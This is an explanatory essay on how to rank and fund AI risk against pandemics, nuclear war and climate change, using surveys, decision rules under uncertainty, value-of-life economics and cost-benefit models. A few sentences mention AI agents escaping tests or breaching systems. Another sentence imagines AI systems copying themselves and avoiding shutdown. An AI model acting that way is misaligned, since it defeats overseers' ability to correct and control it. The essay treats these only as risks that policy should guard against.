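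A rank based on these scores is not a probability or a death toll. The question's wording doesn't make clear whether respondents should assume the event has happened or allow for the chance that it won't. Someone who thinks AI has a small chance of killing everyone could reasonably answer 7 on the first reading and 2 on the second.

The average can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents gave AI a 7 and half gave it a 1, its average score would be 4, the same as if everyone had chosen 4. Ranks remove more information, since the fifth and sixth risks could have nearly equal scores or very different ones. AI can also rise in the ranking without its score increasing if people become less worried about another risk.

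The list also separates "adverse outcomes of AI" from "misinformation and disinformation", which ranked second over two years, and from "cyber insecurity", which ranked sixth. AI can contribute to both, so the low short-term rank of "adverse outcomes of AI" does not mean that respondents saw little danger in AI-generated lies or AI-assisted hacking.

In another question, each respondent chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI got 4% of the choices, while infectious diseases got 1%, as did biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. These figures are shares of first choices rather than probabilities, so a risk that everyone considered the second most likely would have scored zero.

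The answers depend on who responds and which places they are asked about. In a separate survey, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders about the greatest threats to their own countries over the next two years, and AI came first in Germany and Kuwait. The main survey ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025, so its answers do not reflect the breaches by AI agents in 2026.

Such surveys are useful for finding out what influential people worry about, which may affect what governments do. They provide little evidence about which danger is greater.

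### Which parts of AI are on the list

A comparison can also define a hazard so narrowly that most of it is never scored. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) names the military use of AI among the main human-made risks, alongside climate change, biodiversity collapse and weapons of mass destruction. That category would include an AI system that helped a general choose targets or that mistook a radar signal for an attack, but not a chatbot that helped a terrorist make a pathogen or a company's AI agents that escaped from a test.

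Limiting the scope to military AI makes sense because it has identifiable users and governments can negotiate rules for it, as they have for other weapons. But the Foundation's category leaves out most of the routes to an AI catastrophe, so a reader could not use it to judge whether AI in general should be ranked with pandemics.

The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) starts from 302 hazards and identifies ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. AI and climate change are not among the ten because the Council classes both as "transformative processes" that can create or worsen other hazards, much as the UK government treats them as chronic risks.

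### Choosing without a single probability

Governments have to act even when nobody can defend a probability estimate. Researchers call this deep uncertainty and have developed several rules for making decisions under it. Different rules can lead to different policies, even when applied to the same facts.

The table below gives invented losses for four policies in four possible futures. The losses include the harm from AI and the benefits that people give up. "Safeguards" means testing and monitoring, and "licensing" means that companies need permission to train the largest models. A pause does not prevent every loss, because existing systems could still cause harm.

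| Policy | AI stalls | Steady progress | Serious misuse | Loss of control | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Safeguards | 5 | 5 | 20 | 85 | 85 | 25 |
| Licensing | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Pause | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this precautionary principle rules out carrying on as now merely because nobody has proved the danger, but it does not settle which of the other three policies to adopt. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, since precautions have risks of their own. A pause, for example, might delay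 a medicine that would save many lives.

**Minimising the worst loss.** This rule, known as minimax, compares only the worst loss under each policy, and it selects the pause, whose worst loss is 60. The rule needs no probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. Suppose someone adds a fifth future in which a rival country ignores the pause and builds a dangerous system first, with a loss of 90 under a pause and 65 under licensing. The worst loss under a pause is now 90, so the rule selects licensing, even if nobody finds the fifth future likely.

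**Minimising the greatest regret.** Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. If people lose control of AI, a pause does best and loses 60, while licensing loses 70, so the regret from licensing is 10. The greatest regret from licensing in any future is 20, the lowest of the four policies, so this rule selects licensing. A pause does badly because it would give up so much if AI turned out to be safe.

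An odd weakness of the regret rule is that a policy nobody chooses can affect the result. If the government ruled out a pause as politically impossible, the best available result under loss of control would be 70 instead of 60. The greatest regret from safeguards would fall to 15, while that from licensing would stay at 20. The rule would then select safeguards, although neither policy had changed.

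A policy is robust if its results are acceptable across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. If a loss below 25 is acceptable, safeguards pass in three of the four futures, carrying on and licensing in two each, and a pause in none, so this rule selects safeguards. But if losses up to 75 were acceptable, licensing and a pause would pass in all four futures and safeguards in only three. The cut-off is a value judgement, and counting futures treats them all as equally important.

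Each of the last three rules selects a different policy, and none selects carrying on as now. Someone could still prefer to carry on, but would need to believe that the dangerous futures are unlikely. Leaving loss of control aside for simplicity, let p be the probability of serious misuse. The expected losses are:

- carry on as now: 50 × p
- safeguards: 5 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 5 + 15 × p

The two policies have the same expected loss when p is 1/7, or about 14%, and safeguards have the lower expected loss when p is higher than that. Any chance of loss of control lowers this break-even point, because safeguards reduce that loss too. A government that cannot tell whether the probability of misuse is 20% or 60% can therefore still choose between these two policies. If its experts give estimates from 1% to 30%, however, they still need to debate whether the probability is above the break-even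 point.

In practice, searching for robust policies is more useful for improving a plan than for choosing the best one. Robert Lempert, a member of the RAND team, helped develop a method in which a computer tests a policy against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Analysts look for the conditions in which the policy fails, change it and test it again. Willis and colleagues recommend similar stress tests for measures against global catastrophes.

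A simpler version of this test could use the five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), they range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to rapid progress with strong growth, widespread job loss and severe risks. A department could check whether its plans, such as those for retraining workers, would work in each scenario. Five scenarios are few enough for ministers to discuss, but what happens could easily differ from all of them.

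In the table, safeguards fail mainly if people lose control of AI. A government could therefore begin with safeguards and prepare a licensing law to bring into force if independent tests showed that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. This would cost less than licensing if the danger never appeared. It would work only if the tests detected the ability early enough for the law to take effect and companies to comply.

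## Deciding how much priority and money each risk should get

A government that has chosen its safeguards against AI must still decide how much to spend on them, because the same money could pay for vaccines, arms control or clean energy. The next dollar should go to the risk where it would save the most lives, which may not be the largest one. Suppose hazard A has 40 million expected deaths and hazard B has 5 million. If another $10 million would save 200 people when spent on A but 1,000 when spent on B, it should go to B, even though A is eight times as large.

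### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Charities in the effective altruism movement often break this comparison into parts:

lives saved per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the number of lives saved by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in spending would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases total spending, so it is high when few people are working on the problem. These invented figures produce the result above:

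| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more spending | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Current spending | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Increase in spending from an extra $10 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| Lives saved by the extra $10 million | 200 | 1,000 |

Hazard B is smaller and harder to reduce, but an extra $10 million does more there because current spending is a hundred times lower.

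Neglect alone is a poor reason to fund work on a problem, since people may have ignored it because nothing works against it. A well-funded field can also contain an excellent project that nobody has funded. Comparing neglect works best for choosing between broad areas, and a funder still has to examine each project.

Each extra dollar spent on reducing a risk usually achieves less than the one before, partly because precautions overlap. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a detection network would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage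 point, but adding the other would cut it by only a further quarter of a point.

### Current spending

Reliable figures for current spending are scarce. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, and cite Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Spending is probably higher now. The UK government committed an initial £100 million to an AI safety taskforce in 2023, and the large AI companies have their own safety teams.

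The United States alone spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, though Shulman and Thornley consider much of that poorly suited to the most extreme biological threats. Spending on climate change is far larger. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted about $1.9 trillion in climate finance worldwide in 2023.

AI safety appears to be the most neglected of the three areas by these totals, but the totals do not measure the same thing. Much of the climate money pays for solar farms, railways and electric cars, which also provide energy and transport. AI spending is similarly hard to classify, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product.

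### What a small risk of death is worth

Governments use the value of a statistical life to compare lives saved with money spent. It is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, and is not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

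To estimate how much people value a lower risk of death, economists survey them, or observe what they pay for bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

At $10 million per life, the value of removing a 1% risk of death is:

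1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

The $100,000 is more than America's yearly output per person, about $85,000, but it protects all of a person's remaining years. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per person.

The calculation goes beyond the evidence, because most of the data concern risks near 1 in 10,000, and people may not be willing or able to pay a hundred times as much to remove a risk of 1 in 100. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so an analyst who used each country's own figure would count a death in Malawi as a smaller loss than a death in Switzerland. This is a serious problem when comparing global risks.

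### Jones's estimate for AI

The economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with COVID-19 in a March 2025 draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Americans gave up nearly 4% of their economic output, mostly by limiting their activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile.

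The comparison is loose, as Jones admits. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so the danger without them was larger. People also knew that staying at home would slow the virus, while no precaution against AI has such clear evidence.

In his model, a typical person divides each year's income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After ten years there is a one-time risk that AI kills everyone, which is 1% if nothing is spent on reducing it. Spending lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it by less, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending is at its best level when another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra safety that dollar could buy. That level depends on the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness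 of the spending.

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them.

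These results depend heavily on how effective the spending is assumed to be. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If it removed only a tenth, optimal spending in the model would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Jones had no data to estimate this share, so he tried values from 0 to 99%.

The baseline result also fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million per life is worth only about $33,000. The draft appears to mix its units, measuring the value of life in years of consumption but counting ten years of spending as if it were one year's.

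Under the baseline assumptions, even spending 1% of a single year's GDP fails the check, because it would cost $850 per person and buy safety worth about $350. The same spending would pass if a full year's GDP could remove 90% of the removable risk instead of 50%, because the safety would then be worth about $1,140. It would also pass if the risk were 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, instead of 1%.

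The version published as a book chapter keeps the conclusion that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The argument for spending on AI safety may still be right, but these figures only weakly support spending that much. According to Gilson (2026), Jones said in January 2026 that he could not give an exact right number.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even higher figure. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk completely while keeping AI's benefits, even if the probability of doom is as low as the sceptic Yann LeCun believes. This figure measures how valuable such safety would be, but doesn't show that anyone can provide it at that price.

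*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering the AI's incentives to help or harm them. This objection is a reason to question the size of the risk, but it doesn't affect the method, which works with any probability.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if it cares only about Americans. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics and his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war, they put the total risk at 17% over a century. This implies that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the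 chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation uses deliberately cautious figures:

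1. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, a reduction of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Because the benefit may come only after ten years, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. Under less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, it is over 20 times the cost.

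The conclusion depends on the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Their figure makes each dollar about twenty times as effective as in Jones's baseline, though it sounds modest.

The case is strongest for the pandemic measures, which account for about 94% of the package's itemised costs. A pandemic as costly as COVID-19 has happened about once a century, so the case doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts COVID-19's total cost to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

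AI has no such record, but its share of the package is small, at up to $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that money would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Many people who doubt that AI is likely to kill billions could accept that research might lower the risk by that much, unless they think the total risk is below 1 in 65,000.

Cost-benefit analysis for one country also undervalues measures that protect everyone. A $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Replacing fossil fuels raises the same problem, because most of the benefit from one country's effort goes to people elsewhere.

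### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis can fail when the worst outcomes have no clear limit. Weitzman (2009) proved a version of this, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Under a common assumption in economics, if consumption fell to a tenth of today's level, people would value an extra dollar a hundred times as much. Scientists estimate the range of possible outcomes from limited data, so they are unsure how wide it is and must give extreme outcomes a higher probability than a bell curve would.

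As an invented example, suppose each tenfold fall in future consumption is ten times less likely than the one before but makes an extra dollar a hundred times more valuable. Each fall then adds ten times as much to the expected value of that dollar as the one before, so the total grows without limit as the analyst includes worse outcomes. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost anything today to secure a little more for the future.

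To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a lowest possible level of consumption, which depends on how highly people value the survival of civilisation. If they value it at 100 times yearly consumption per person, the lowest level is 1% of today's consumption, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. The answer grows without limit as this value rises. The assumed value, which nobody can test, may therefore matter more than the discount rate that economists usually argue about.

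The economist William Nordhaus (2010), who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions about uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman's temperature figures are also out of date. He used a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these numbers wildly uncertain. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2 and 5°C of warming, although that range leaves out some of the slow feedbacks Weitzman included.

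The theorem is a good reason to examine extreme outcomes, but it can't be used to rank AI against climate change. If the expected loss from each is unlimited, neither is larger than the other. Jones avoids this problem by giving each life a finite value, so even extinction is a finite loss.

### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that preventing every catastrophe can be a mistake even when preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless prevented, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later.

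| Policy | Consumption now | Future consumption | Welfare (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 42.25 | 42.25 | −4.73 |

Preventing each of the two catastrophes would cost 35% of society's consumption, and the best policy is to prevent exactly one. While both threaten, society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent one of them, so the first is worth preventing. Paying for it makes people poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. They would then give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the other, which is less than it costs.

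Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which the best policy is to leave the most serious one alone and prevent the other two.

Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven threats: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They did not include AI. In their results, a society with moderate aversion to risk should prevent all of these except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With higher aversion, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They call their inputs speculative, so the example is more useful for showing that the choice is sensitive to risk aversion than for deciding which threats to ignore.

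This result matters only when the total cost is a large part of the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package would average about $40 billion a year, or 0.14% of American output, so paying for the AI research in it would hardly affect whether the country could also afford the vaccines. But a government that accepted Jones's 15.8% for AI could not simply add similar shares for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

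Other risks also raise or lower the value of preventing a given one, depending on the kind of harm. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a second threat to consumption makes preventing the first more valuable, because people expect to be poorer. A second threat to life can make preventing the first less valuable, because a person who is likely to die in a nuclear war, for example, gains fewer expected years from safer AI.

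### Future generations and tiny probabilities

All these estimates mainly count people alive now. When Jones adds the welfare of one future generation as large as the present one, his baseline estimate rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Longtermists, who think that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority, would count far more people. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives. Risks that could end humanity would then take priority over almost everything else, so AI and engineered pathogens would rank far above ordinary pandemics and famines.

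The main opposing view is that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so on this view extinction is terrible only because of the people it kills. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so what governments do about climate change will alter which people are alive in 2200. A strict version of the view would therefore imply that severe warming harms almost none of those people, as long as their lives are worth living.

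Economists often give future lives less weight by discounting them. At 7% a year, a death in 100 years counts for about 1/870 of a death today, and at 3% for about 1/19. They usually justify this partly on the grounds that money can earn a return in the meantime. Critics reply that a life is not worth less because it comes later, and some economists set the discount rate for time itself at zero.

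Shulman and Thornley argue that governments cannot base policy on the strongest version of concern for future generations, though they do not reject that concern altogether. The strongest version would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would reject this. They also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the reduction in existential risk, because the best measures are the same under both approaches. This depends on returns falling steeply as spending rises, which is plausible but unproven for AI.

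One proposal would let governments spend what citizens are willing to give for the distant future. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. That willingness could change. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with the death of nearly everyone. The share was 50% among those asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

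Philosophers also disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of vast losses. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that people should multiply probability by value even when the probability is minute, because the alternatives have worse implications. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) for ignoring probabilities below some threshold, because otherwise you would have to give your wallet to a stranger who promised a large enough reward, as long as you thought the promise had any chance of being true.

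A threshold for ignoring small probabilities can exclude projects that matter in combination. If a thousand projects each lower a risk by one in a million, ignoring each of them means ignoring a combined reduction of one in a thousand. The dispute matters less for AI than it may seem, because the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, are not tiny by the standards of public safety. Acting on them doesn't require an unusual theory of probability. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would need such a theory to justify acting, unless the precaution were very cheap.

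### Which risks people notice

Governments often spend more on the risks that worry the public most, but public worry does not closely match expected deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people fear hazards more when they seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, unfamiliar or poorly understood. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings more closely matched annual deaths.

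James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". People are more afraid of flying than of driving, although driving is more dangerous. He thinks AI worries people so much partly because they do not understand it and feel they have no control over it.

This explains why AI might get more attention than its death toll so far would justify. It does not show that the fear is mistaken, because a few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. The same habit of mind may lead people to neglect familiar dangers such as influenza.

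Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors urged people in 2023 to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. All groups then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious each would be.

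Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. The only sign of distraction from present harms came in the second experiment, where their rated impact fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

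Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the team work for campaigning organisations, which have a practical interest in knowing what persuades the public.

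Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, so their results do not show how years of news coverage might affect those opinions. They also did not study budgets. People can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but a ministry with a fixed research budget can fund more work on one only by cutting something else.
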